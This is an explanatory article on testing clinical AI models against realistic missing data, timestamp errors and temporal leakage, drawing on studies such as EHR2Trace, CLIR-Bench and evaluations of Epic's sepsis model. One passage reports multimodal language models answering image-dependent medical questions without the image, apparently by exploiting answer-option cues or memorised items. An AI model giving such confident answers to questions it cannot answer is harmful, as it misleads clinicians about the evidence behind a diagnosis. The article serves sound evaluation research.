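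A direct test keeps the specimen the same, changes the scanner or the stain, and counts how many diagnoses change. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* simulates four other staining conditions on the same slides and tests 306 classifiers that detect microsatellite instability, a DNA repair fault that affects the choice of cancer treatment. The classifiers' accuracy on the original slides was weakly related to their robustness (r = −0.28), so a hospital can't infer one from the other.

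A second test would deliberately build the shortcut into the training data. The researchers would train a classifier on data in which most diseased patients come from scanner A and most healthy ones from scanner B, then reverse the pairing in the test data. A classifier that ignores the scanner would lose no accuracy, while one that relies on it would do worse the stronger the pairing was in training.

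Both tests are possible for chest X-rays, although the first needs some help from manufacturers. A department could keep the raw detector data from one exposure and run it through two versions of the processing software. The patient would receive no extra radiation, and any change in the diagnosis would come from the processing. This test would not measure differences between detectors, so researchers would still have to measure those with phantoms.

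## Missing data in health records

A health record consists mostly of gaps, whereas a chest X-ray has a value for every pixel, even when the exposure is poor. Of the 89,491 Dutch patients in *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (van Os, Kanning and colleagues, 2022), fewer than a quarter had a blood pressure reading in their first year of data. Researchers usually test a model against gaps by deleting more values at random. But real gaps seldom arise at random, and a model may have learned from them, so the reason values are missing can matter more than the number missing.

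### Three mechanisms

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of a gap depends on. The scheme goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which shows when an analyst can ignore the process that causes the gaps. In the notation of *Concepts in incomplete data*, a textbook chapter, $Y_{\text{obs}}$ is the recorded values and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ is the true values that are missing. $R$ is 0 where a value is missing and 1 where it is present, and $\psi$ is the parameters of the process that produces the gaps.

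**Missing completely at random (MCAR).** Every value has the same chance of being missing:

$$\Pr(R=0\mid Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}},\psi)=\Pr(R=0\mid\psi)$$

Health record data can be missing completely at random (MCAR), for example when a porter drops a rack of blood tubes. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a similar example, a weighing scale whose batteries have run out.

**Missing at random (MAR).** The chance of a gap depends only on things that are in the record:

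$$\Pr(R=0\mid Y_{\text{obs}},Y_{\text{mis}},\psi)=\Pr(R=0\mid Y_{\text{obs}},\psi)$$

Suppose doctors order a test for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues get too little oxygen, more often when the recorded blood pressure is low, and nothing else affects their decision. Patients without a lactate result are then healthier on average than those with one, but among patients with the same recorded blood pressure, the two groups are alike. Statisticians call such results "missing at random", a misleading name because whether a result is missing depends on blood pressure.

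When data are **missing not at random (MNAR)**, the formula doesn't simplify, because the chance that a value is missing also depends on something outside the record, possibly the value itself. For example, a doctor may order a lactate test because the patient looks grey and clammy, but not record the patient's appearance.

Van Os and colleagues think blood pressure in their records is most likely missing not at random (MNAR), because GPs measure it for biological, psychological and social reasons that the record doesn't fully capture. The values are at least not missing purely by chance, since GPs had measured blood pressure in 34.2% of the patients who later had a cardiovascular event and in 22.9% of the others.

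An analyst can't tell MAR from MNAR by looking at the data, because the values that would settle the question are the missing ones. A benchmark designer is better placed, since the designer still has the values that the program deletes and can choose the mechanism. *Concepts in incomplete data* gives a formula that produces all three. If $Y_1$ is blood pressure and $Y_2$ is lactate, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance of deleting a lactate result is

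$$\Pr(R_2=0)=\psi_0+\psi_1\frac{e^{Y_1}}{1+e^{Y_1}}+\psi_2\frac{e^{Y_2}}{1+e^{Y_2}}$$

Setting $(\psi_0,\psi_1,\psi_2)$ to $(0.5,0,0)$ deletes half of the results completely at random. With $(0,1,0)$ the deletion depends on blood pressure, and with $(0,0,1)$ it depends on lactate itself. All three settings delete about half of the results, so a table that listed only the deletion rate would not distinguish them. As written, the formula tends to delete high values. To imitate doctors who skip the test in healthy-looking patients, the designer would reverse the sign of $Y_2$.

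Even this method works only on recorded results. The lactate of untested patients is unknown, so simulated gaps are always added to the real ones.

### What a test order reveals

Clinicians order tests for patients they worry about, so whether a result exists can carry information about the patient, which is called informative missingness. In the largest demonstration, *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and tried to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later.

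For 233 of the 272 tests, having an order, regardless of the result, was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, which include tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups. Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and the timing of its order (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests.

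White blood cell counts are the clearest example.

| White blood cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, ordered at 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Abnormally high, ordered at 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Abnormally low, ordered at 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |

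A doctor who orders a blood count at 4 a.m. probably has a sick patient. Early morning tests mostly come from patients already in hospital, and Agniel and colleagues found that this explains some, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Their models were deliberately simple, each using one type of test, and the data date from 2005 and 2006. A modern model that already uses vital signs, drugs and notes would probably gain less from the hour of one blood test.

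The amount of data in a record also varies with how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Patients with severe disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale of physical status) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

A model can reasonably use these patterns, but they come from staff habits, which can change even when the patients don't. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections from central lines, gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for routine checks because managers have made it part of their job evaluations. The box would then be ticked for every patient, and the model would lose information it had relied on.

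### Random-deletion sweeps

The usual synthetic test deletes a fixed share of values at random, fills the gaps with a standard method, and repeats this at rising rates. Like an image sweep, it's easy to run and produces a tidy curve. But researchers often delete values only from the training data, so the test doesn't show how a model performs when a new patient's record is incomplete, which is what a hospital would want to know.

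In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Diagnostic Decision Pathways Using Electronic Health Records*, Muyama, Neuraz and Coulet (2024) used artificial patients to test models that request one piece of information at a time until they reach a diagnosis. On complete data, the best of these models diagnosed types of anaemia with 96.6% accuracy and lupus with 98.8%. As the researchers removed more values, every model got worse, and a support vector machine declined fastest. A decision tree held up best for anaemia, but the researchers had also used a decision tree to assign the anaemia diagnoses. They removed values only from the training set and kept the test records complete, so the experiment measured how well models learn from incomplete records, not how well trained models diagnose patients from them.

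The same caveat applies to a more striking result from Li, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction*. Their model, HealthPoint, predicts death in hospital from clinical notes and a series of vital signs and laboratory results. When a patient lacks one of these two types of data, the model reconstructs it from the other and from similar patients. The data come from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, where 56% of the training patients already lacked one of the two types. Li and colleagues raised this share to 75% and then 90%. The table shows four of the eight methods they compared. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when deaths are rare, and F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold. All scores are out of 100.

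| Method | AUROC, 56% → 90% | AUPRC, 56% → 90% | F1, 56% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPoint | 92.1 → 91.8 | 68.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 62.2 |
| FlexCare | 91.6 → 91.5 | 67.2 → 66.4 | 60.2 → 56.7 |
| RedCore | 91.7 → 91.0 | 67.2 → 62.4 | 60.3 → 55.5 |
| MUSE | 91.4 → 91.1 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 57.2 → 52.4 |

None of the eight methods lost more than 1.1 points of AUROC, and four of HealthPoint's seven competitors lost less than it did, so HealthPoint's flat AUROC is no evidence of unusual robustness. It may well still be the best model here, since it had the highest scores at every rate. The other measures are more revealing than AUROC. RedCore, for example, lost 0.7 points of AUROC but nearly 5 points of both AUPRC and F1.

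The "90%" is the share of training patients who lack one of the two data types. Every patient still has the other, and one in ten has both. The share of test patients with a gap stayed at 55% in every row. (According to the published counts, about 43% of training patients lack notes but only 13% of test patients do, while the pattern is reversed for vital signs. The columns may have been swapped.) Simulating a hospital suddenly losing its notes would require the opposite experiment, in which a model trained on ordinary data is tested on records with more and more gaps.

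### One test result, three kinds of gap

Suppose a hospital's doctors measure lactate in 300 of 1,000 patients, and 75 of the 300 die, as do 35 of the other 700. A model whose only input is whether a lactate result exists would learn to predict a 25% risk of death for patients with a result and 5% for patients without one.

A tester now deletes half of the results at random. The deletion doesn't depend on how ill the patients are, so the death rate among the 150 patients who still have a result stays at 25%. The other 150, with 37.5 deaths on average, join the 700 who were never tested. The group without a result now has 850 patients and 72.5 deaths on average, a rate of 8.5%.

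During a laboratory outage, no patient has a result, so the "missing" group includes all 1,000 patients in the hospital, of whom 110 (11%) die.

Finally, the hospital starts measuring lactate in every patient on admission, and the death rate among patients with a recorded lactate is now 11%.

| | Death rate, recorded | Death rate, missing | Deaths the model predicts | Actual deaths | AUROC | Patients above a 20% alarm threshold |
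|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 25% | 5% | 110 | 110 | 0.71 | 300 |
| Half deleted at random | 25% | 8.5% | 80 | 110 | 0.61 | 150 |
| Outage | – | 11% | 50 | 110 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Everyone tested | 11% | – | 250 | 110 | 0.50 | 1,000 |

The patients and deaths are the same in every row. The outage makes the model predict fewer than half as many deaths as actually occur and raise no alarms, while the new policy makes it predict more than twice as many as occur and raise an alarm for every patient. AUROC is 0.50 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell these failures apart.

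The formal missingness mechanisms don't separate these cases either. An outage is missing completely at random because every patient has the same 100% chance of a missing result. The model is affected by how the pattern of missing data differs from the one it trained on. *Prediction with Missing Data* (2026) calls this difference a missingness shift, and warns that developers can cause one by building a model with measurements that won't be available when the hospital uses it. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses a related term, clinical presence shift, for a change in the observation process while the patients, and the link between their condition and their outcome, stay the same. The testing policy is a shift of this kind.

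A random sweep approaches the outage at high deletion rates. With 90% of the results deleted, the death rate in the missing group is 10.6%. But no deletion rate can reproduce the policy, because deletion can't create results for patients whom nobody tested. A designer could instead start with records from a hospital that tests everyone, delete the results of patients whom doctors would not normally have tested, train the model on what remains, and test it on the complete records. The difficult part is deciding which patients doctors would not have tested.

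### Patterns to simulate

Most real gaps come in blocks: many values disappear together, for a shared reason.

| Pattern | What disappears | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory outage | All new laboratory results for several hours | Delete every result in one time window and keep the vital signs |
| Disconnected device | One patient's heart rate, oxygen level and other signals from the same monitor | Delete the linked signals together for minutes or hours |
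| Ward that charts less often | Most routine readings, for the whole stay | Keep one reading in four for every patient on the chosen wards |
| Transfer from another hospital | Everything from before the patient arrived | Delete the earlier history of patients who resemble real transfers |
| Data type absent | All notes or all images | Delete the whole type, for everyone or for one site |

Long blocks of missing readings are harder for a model to handle than scattered gaps. If a monitor stores one heart rate an hour and a tester deletes 30% of the readings at random, the chance that any given six consecutive readings are all deleted is $0.3^6$, or about 1 in 1,400, so there is nearly always a recent value to carry forward. Disconnecting the device for six hours removes all six. If the software then carries the last value forward, the model receives a constant heart rate for a period when none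 was measured.

Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, point out that patients may use several institutions, so one site's record can lack critical events. A test that simulates transfers by deleting the histories of randomly chosen patients would miss how transferred patients differ from the rest, such as in how ill they are when they arrive.

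A ward that charts less often could mislead a model that has learned to associate few readings with good health. Its patients may also differ from those on other wards in ways that matter for fairness. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that gaps can reflect unequal access to measurements. A benchmark should therefore report results for such wards separately.

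### Imputation and missingness flags

Imputation fills the empty cells of a record, and a missingness flag marks each cell that was empty. Both can change the result of every test above.

A flag gives the model the information in the lactate table directly. It helps while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, but causes the errors in the last three rows when they don't. According to *Prediction with Missing Data*, knowing which values are present makes predictions more accurate in principle, but a large enough shift can cancel the gain.

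Even without the flag, a model can learn from which values are missing. Suppose the developer fills in every missing lactate with 1.5, a typical healthy value. In the training data, 700 patients have a lactate of exactly 1.5, and 5% of them die. A decision tree can learn to treat 1.5 as a flag. During an outage every patient gets 1.5, so the tree underestimates the risk just as the flagged model did. More elaborate ways of filling gaps can also reveal which values were missing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate neural network to fill the gaps among 39 laboratory measurements, and reports that the measurement pattern remained partly accessible to the prediction model.

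Multiple imputation estimates each missing value several times from the patient's other data, to allow for uncertainty. It suits random deletion well, because the deleted results resemble the surviving results of similar patients. It can still work in an outage if the developer saved the fitted imputation model, since there are no new lactate results for fitting another. But that model was fitted to patients whom doctors chose to test. If those patients looked ill in ways that weren't recorded, its estimates will be too high for everyone else. If everyone is tested, no values are missing, and a model without flags should do better than one with them. The model without flags could still overestimate the risk of a patient with a normal lactate, because doctors had been worried even about the patients with normal results in its training data.

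Van Os and colleagues compared three ways of preparing training data for a model of cardiovascular risk.

| Treatment of gaps in the training data | Training patients | C-statistic | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple imputation | 62,644 | 0.67 | Good |
| Population average filled in | 62,548 | 0.66 | Good |
| Patients with gaps dropped | 7,601 | 0.62 | Risk too high |

(The C-statistic is a version of AUROC for events that happen over time.) Dropping patients with missing data hurt performance most. The few who remained were sicker, with an event rate of 11.4% against 7.5% in the full set, and the model's predictions for all patients reflected that higher rate. Filling gaps with simple averages worked almost as well as multiple imputation, but this may not hold in intensive care, where values change by the hour. The test data were prepared the same way every time, so the comparison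 doesn't show which method would work best during an outage.

A benchmark can measure this trade-off by building the model with and without missing-value flags and testing both versions on the ordinary test set and on each realistic pattern of missing data. If the flags raise AUROC by one point on ordinary days but lower it by ten during an outage, the hospital can weigh that against how often its laboratory system fails. The comparison should also include calibration.

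### When the image is missing

For models that read images and text, the simplest missing-data test is to remove the image. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice questions from the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of the skin. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models, most of which have since been replaced by newer versions.

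| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

A small drop in accuracy without the image isn't necessarily a fault, because a good doctor could also answer from the text if it described the case fully. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is true of many JAMA questions, so they selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored above 37% without it.

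The models must have found clues elsewhere. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's text-only score fell to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with answers from unrelated questions, it fell to 20.0%, the score expected from guessing. Unrelated options should be easier to reject, and when GPT-5 had the image, its score did rise, to 90.9%. Without the image, its success seems to have depended on the original set of options. It may have seen the questions in training, since many are public, or the way examiners choose wrong answers may give away the right one.

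GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without images because it mostly refused to answer. In a clinic that would be the safest response, but the benchmark ranks it last. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" did little to make the models abstain. Their accuracy instead rose by 5 to 8 points, apparently because they treated the change as leaving one fewer wrong answer to rule out. A useful test needs to score a refusal separately from a wrong diagnosis, and to count a confident answer to an unanswerable question as a failure even when it is correct.

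Replacing the image lowered accuracy more than shuffling the answer options. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues swapped the original image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to reliance on memorised pairs of images and answers.

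When data are missing, a fair way to judge mortality models and other multimodal predictors is to compare them with a second model trained only on the data that remain. If a model that uses notes and X-rays does worse without the X-rays than a model trained on notes alone, it handles the missing data badly. If the two do equally well, the drop in performance reflects only the missing information.

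The choice of patients matters here as much as it did for lactate. In the MIMIC-IV data that Li and colleagues used, 85% of the training patients had no chest X-ray from the 48 hours before discharge, presumably often because nobody thought they needed one. Deleting the X-rays of the other 15% simulates a failure of the image archive, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles the 85% who had none.

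## Timing errors in health records

A correct test result in a health record can still spoil the evaluation of a model if it has the wrong time. In the earlier example, a nurse draws blood at 6 a.m. and the result enters the record at 11 a.m. A researcher who later tests a model on the stored data may place the result at 6 a.m. The model's 7 a.m. prediction would then use a result that wasn't available until 11 a.m.

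### A blood test and a diagnosis code

Every blood test produces a series of timestamps. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the main stages. The clock times below are an invented example.

| Time | Stage | What a live model can read |
|---|---|---|
| 5:30 | A doctor orders the test | The order |
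| 6:00 | A nurse draws the blood | The order |
| 10:00 | The laboratory has a preliminary result | Usually still only the order |
| 11:00 | The laboratory validates and files the result | The value |
| 15:00 | The laboratory corrects the result | The corrected value |

Research extracts typically keep the collection time (6:00) and the time of the final result (11:00). Some keep only the time of the last change, here 15:00, and they rarely include the value before the correction. Other details can arrive later than the value. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) found that the flag marking a result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result at the University of Michigan.

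The event time is when something happened to the patient (6:00), and the availability time is when a model could first read about it (11:00). A fair test of a prediction made at time $\tau$ uses an event only if the later of these two times has passed:

$$\max(t_{\text{event}},\,t_{\text{available}})\le\tau$$

The later time is usually the availability time, except for entries such as ward transfers, which staff sometimes make before the patient moves. Breaking the rule causes temporal leakage, in which a model is trained or tested on information that would not yet have been available when it made its prediction. The rule applies only to the model's inputs. To decide when a patient's kidneys began to fail, Albu and colleagues recommend the collection time, because the outcome should reflect the patient's condition rather than delays in recording it.

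Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to two patients from MIMIC-IV in *EHR2Trace*. One had a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, and the result became available at 48 hours, so a model predicting at 44 hours must not use it. The other had a lung fluid sample taken at hour 554, but the result was recorded as available at hour 2,013, two months later and just before the end of the stay. The doctors are unlikely to have waited two months for a first reading, so the stored time probably belongs to a late update. If so, the rule hides findings that the doctors had known for weeks.

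Diagnosis codes are harder to place in time. Suppose a patient arrives on Monday, has a cardiac arrest on Thursday and dies on Friday. The following week, a coder reads the notes and assigns a code for cardiac arrest. The database links this code to the admission, usually without a timestamp. If a conversion program gives the code the admission time, the record shows the cardiac arrest on Monday. A model running during the stay would not have had access to the code at any point. Albu and colleagues suggest placing such codes at the end of the admission.

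### Four timing faults

Each of the following faults can leak future information or hide information that was already available, depending on which time the researcher uses. All the examples except the last concern a prediction made at 9:00.

| Fault | How it leaks the future | How it hides the present |
|---|---|---|
| Late filing | A nurse sees the patient at 8:20 and types the observation at 10:13. A test that goes by the 8:20 stamp includes it. | The live model does not have the observation, although the nurse already does. |
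| Backdating | A nurse changes a dressing at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, and the software stamps it 8:00. A test includes a task that nobody had yet done. | A corrected result replaces the original under the old time, so a test lacks the value that staff acted on. |
| Clock offset | A monitor's clock runs 20 minutes slow, so a reading from 9:10 carries the time 8:50. | The clock runs 20 minutes fast, so a reading from 8:50 carries the time 9:10. |
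| Loss of order | A drug order has a date but no time. The developer places it at midnight, and a noon prediction uses an evening order. | The developer places it at the end of the day, and a noon prediction lacks a morning order. |

Late filing leaves the event time correct, so a researcher can repair the test if the database also stores the filing time, but backdating makes the event time wrong. Albu and colleagues describe clusters of timestamps at exactly 8:00 or 23:00 as a warning sign, because software often fills in the planned time of a task or the start of a shift.

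Clock offsets are most harmful when a model compares signals from different devices. If the blood pressure monitor's clock is behind and the drug pump's clock is correct, a fall in pressure caused by a drug can appear to happen before the drug was given. A time zone error can have the same effect, with a shift of hours. A hospital could measure its own offsets by comparing each device's clock with the server's.

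Albu and colleagues propose a useful check for leaks introduced in data preparation. The check is to process a complete admission all at once, then again step by step as the data would have arrived, and compare the results at each prediction time. Any difference means that information from later in the stay has reached an earlier prediction.

### What backdated diagnoses do to a mortality model

The program EHR2Trace converts hospital records into standard research formats and stores the time each event happened separately from the time its data became available. Yang and colleagues used it to measure how much timing errors can distort an evaluation.

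They took 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients and used each one's first hospital stay of at least 72 hours. The task was to predict death in hospital or within a day of discharge, which happened to 3.2% of patients. The model was a logistic regression whose inputs were counts of the codes in each record. Yang and colleagues kept the outcome labels, the division of patients into training and test groups, and the fitting procedure the same, and built the patients' histories under three rules:

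- Available data only: an event counts if both its event time and its availability time have passed.
- Event time only: an event counts as soon as it has happened, even if its result isn't back.
- Backdated diagnoses: all diagnoses from the current stay count from the moment of admission.

They trained a separate model under each rule, then tested each model on the histories built under the other rules. The table shows AUROC on 13,052 held-out patients.

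| Hours after admission | Trained and tested on available data | Trained and tested on backdated data | Trained on backdated data, tested on available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

A researcher who unknowingly backdated the diagnoses would report a score of 0.965 at six hours. In a hospital, the same model would read histories containing only the available data and would score about 0.642. Yang and colleagues call this drop of 0.323 (interval 0.295 to 0.352) evaluation inflation.

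The other gap, between 0.642 and 0.829, comes from training. Both models were tested without backdated diagnoses, and the one trained on them scored 0.188 lower (0.161 to 0.215). This is probably because codes such as cardiac arrest explain so many deaths in the training data that the model gives too little weight to the weaker predictors available at six hours. The codes are always absent that early, so the model has little else to use. Comparing only the two matched scores, 0.965 and 0.829, would show a difference of 0.136 and underestimate how far the backdated model's score would fall in use.

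The failure is clearer in the area under the precision-recall curve. The model trained on backdated data scored 0.654 on backdated data but 0.071 on available data, where random ranking would score about 0.03. The model trained on available data scored 0.222.

Ignoring availability times made much less difference. When tested only on data available at prediction time, the model trained by event time alone came within 0.012 AUROC of the model trained on available data. This is weak evidence that late laboratory results matter little, because the inputs were counts, which recorded that a patient had had a lactate test but not that the lactate was high. A model that uses the values could lose more performance when they arrive late.

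The fair score also depends on assumptions about when data became available. Where a source has no availability time, EHR2Trace uses the event time and marks the event. This affected 11.3% of timed events in MIMIC-IV, 51.0% in a private dataset from Johns Hopkins and 99.8% in one from the University of Colorado. If some of those MIMIC-IV events became available later than their event times, the "available" histories still leak a little future information and 0.829 is too high. In the Colorado data, filtering by availability would be almost the same as filtering by event time. EHR2Trace also doesn't track revisions to individual fields.

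Requiring a 72-hour stay also leaks future information, because nobody knows at six hours who will stay that long. It also removes everyone who dies on the first or second day. The scores therefore don't show how well a model would perform on all new admissions in a hospital. The comparison between rules is more reliable, since each rule used the same patients.

### Shuffled, missing and jittered times in CLIR-Bench

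Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CLIR-BENCH*, altered the timing of records more directly. CLIR-Bench has 6,600 multiple-choice questions about 500 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. One question asks for the diastolic blood pressure at the moment when the systolic pressure was lowest. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%, and each comes with a list of the observations needed to answer it. The benchmark has five perturbations:

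- Delete observations that the answer doesn't depend on.
- Insert long gaps among such observations.
- Remove the timestamps.
- Add random jitter to the timestamps of observations that the answer doesn't depend on.
- Shuffle the order in which the observations appear, with their timestamps unchanged.

The language model Qwen3.6 was the most sensitive. Its accuracy fell by 5.5 points under shuffling, 3.2 when the timestamps were removed and 2.0 under jitter. ITFormer, a model built for time series, lost about one point under shuffling and jitter. The losses were larger on some tasks. Shuffling lowered accuracy by 15.7 points on questions that require a summary of the patient's course, and removing the timestamps lowered it by 6.6 points on questions like the one about diastolic pressure.

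Models also changed their answers when Nie and colleagues deleted only irrelevant observations and kept the necessary evidence. Qwen3.6 did so in 32.2% of cases. A group of forecasting models changed answers in 54.6% of grouped examples and switched between right and wrong in 28.5%, although their average accuracy barely changed. Average accuracy can miss this instability because new mistakes and lucky corrections cancel out.

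But the models in these stress tests scored close to chance even before any perturbation. Qwen3.6 scored 25.0% overall, and the other models in the stress results scored between about 24% and 27%. A model that picked a new option at random each time would switch 75% of its answers and change between right and wrong 37.5% of the time, so models close to guessing should have high switching rates. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues edited the evidence so that a different option became correct, and the models followed the change in under 1.2% of cases on average. If a model's answers don't depend on the evidence, altering the timestamps reveals little about how it handles clinical timing. The summary task is the most informative exception, because Qwen3.6 scored 74% on it before the perturbations. GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 50% overall, would be a better subject for the same tests.

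The shuffling test leaves the timestamps intact, so a program could sort the observations back into order before they reach the model. A loss of performance under shuffling is therefore a fault in how the model processes a list, which software can easily prevent. Removing the timestamps is closer to the case where a hospital stores only the date of two same-day events and no program can recover which came first.

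### Why random jitter can't imitate a delay

Jitter moves some observations earlier and others later, whereas a laboratory result can only arrive after the blood draw. This difference in direction matters more than the size of the error.

Suppose nurses draw blood every $T$ hours and each result becomes readable after a delay $d$. If a model reads the record at random moments, and results don't overtake one another, the average age of the newest result is

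$$\text{average age}=\frac{T}{2}+\mathbb{E}[d]$$

With a draw every six hours and no delay, the newest result is on average three hours old. A five-hour delay raises this average to eight hours. If the results instead have zero-mean jitter of up to one hour in either direction, the average stays at three hours because early results cancel out late ones. Stronger zero-mean jitter would not change the average either.

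Jittering would also make half of the results readable before the nurse had drawn the blood. A jitter test therefore mixes a little leakage with a little delay, and a model could pass it without having to work from old data. To imitate late filing, the tester has to keep each event time fixed and move only the availability time, always to a later point.

Even one-sided delays make the test too easy if the tester draws each one independently. When a data feed fails, everything that passes through it is late together. Delays probably also depend on the patient. A laboratory may process urgent samples first, while a nurse whose patient is deteriorating may not type anything for hours. Testers can copy delays of this kind from records that store both times, as MIMIC-IV does for laboratory results. Nie and colleagues' jitter leaves the necessary observations alone so that the correct answer stays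 correct, but this excludes cases in which a necessary observation is late.

### From the research warehouse to the live record

Ötles and colleagues compared stored and live data for a model already running in a hospital. The model estimates each patient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They developed it on data from the University of Michigan's research warehouse, where entries arrive between a day and a week after staff make them. They built a faster data feed for live use, with a delay of under eight hours, the length of a nursing shift. The model then ran for a year without showing its scores to clinicians.

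Afterwards they extracted the same year's data again from the warehouse, so a reader can separate the effect of the new year from that of the data feed.

| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live feed | 0.767 | 0.189 |

(The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.) The total loss of AUROC between the first row and the last is 0.011. It splits into two parts:

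$$0.011=\underbrace{(0.778-0.783)}_{\text{new year}}+\underbrace{(0.783-0.767)}_{\text{live feed}}=-0.005+0.016$$

The model did slightly better on data from the new year, but the live feed lowered its performance by more than that gain. However, only 188 patients in the live year had the infection, and neither the total loss nor the part due to the feed was statistically significant. The Brier score got worse mainly because of the new year. It is also very poor throughout, since giving every patient a risk of zero would produce a better score, about 0.007. The model's risk scores can therefore rank patients but are much too high as probabilities.

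The individual inputs differed more than the AUROC suggests. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live feed and the warehouse on at least one patient-day, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. To find out which differences affected performance, the researchers replaced one group of live inputs at a time with the warehouse version, using data from the first half of the year. Replacing medication history raised the AUROC the most, from 0.769 to 0.787. Replacing current medications raised it by 0.005, and replacing laboratory results or vital signs did not improve it.

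Medication orders are a problem because doctors often cancel or change them, and the data warehouse keeps only the final version. The researchers therefore switched the model from orders to records of drugs that nurses had given, which arrive later but seldom change.

Outright failures of the data feed distorted individual patients' risk scores the most. The live system failed to run on 10 of 356 days, partly because a fault delayed the admissions data between mid-December and February. Only 46 patients had live and warehouse risk scores that differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of them had many days on which the system had failed. An evaluation that reported only the AUROC for the whole year would have hidden these differences.

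These results agree with Yang and colleagues' finding that ordinary filing delays do much less harm than backdated diagnoses. But both models predicted outcomes that develop over days. A delay of a few hours should matter more for a condition that doctors must treat within hours.

### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's suspicion

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is such a condition. Epic, a health record software company, sells a widely used model that scores patients' risk of sepsis throughout their stay. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, using three cut-offs for which scores counted.

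| Scores that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs that clinicians suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient formally met the criteria. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already begun treatment.

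This problem can occur even if every timestamp is correct. The antibiotic order was already in the record when the model read it, so filtering by availability would not remove the order. The alert arrives too late to give the doctor new information. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, which may explain part of the fall to 0.47. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.

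Results from emergency departments agree with Kamran's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Version 1 of the model alerted staff a median of 0 minutes before sepsis onset. The official onset may itself be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition, a common training label. Most evaluations would count an alert three hours before a patient met that definition as early, but it would come four hours after the average start time the clinicians recommended.

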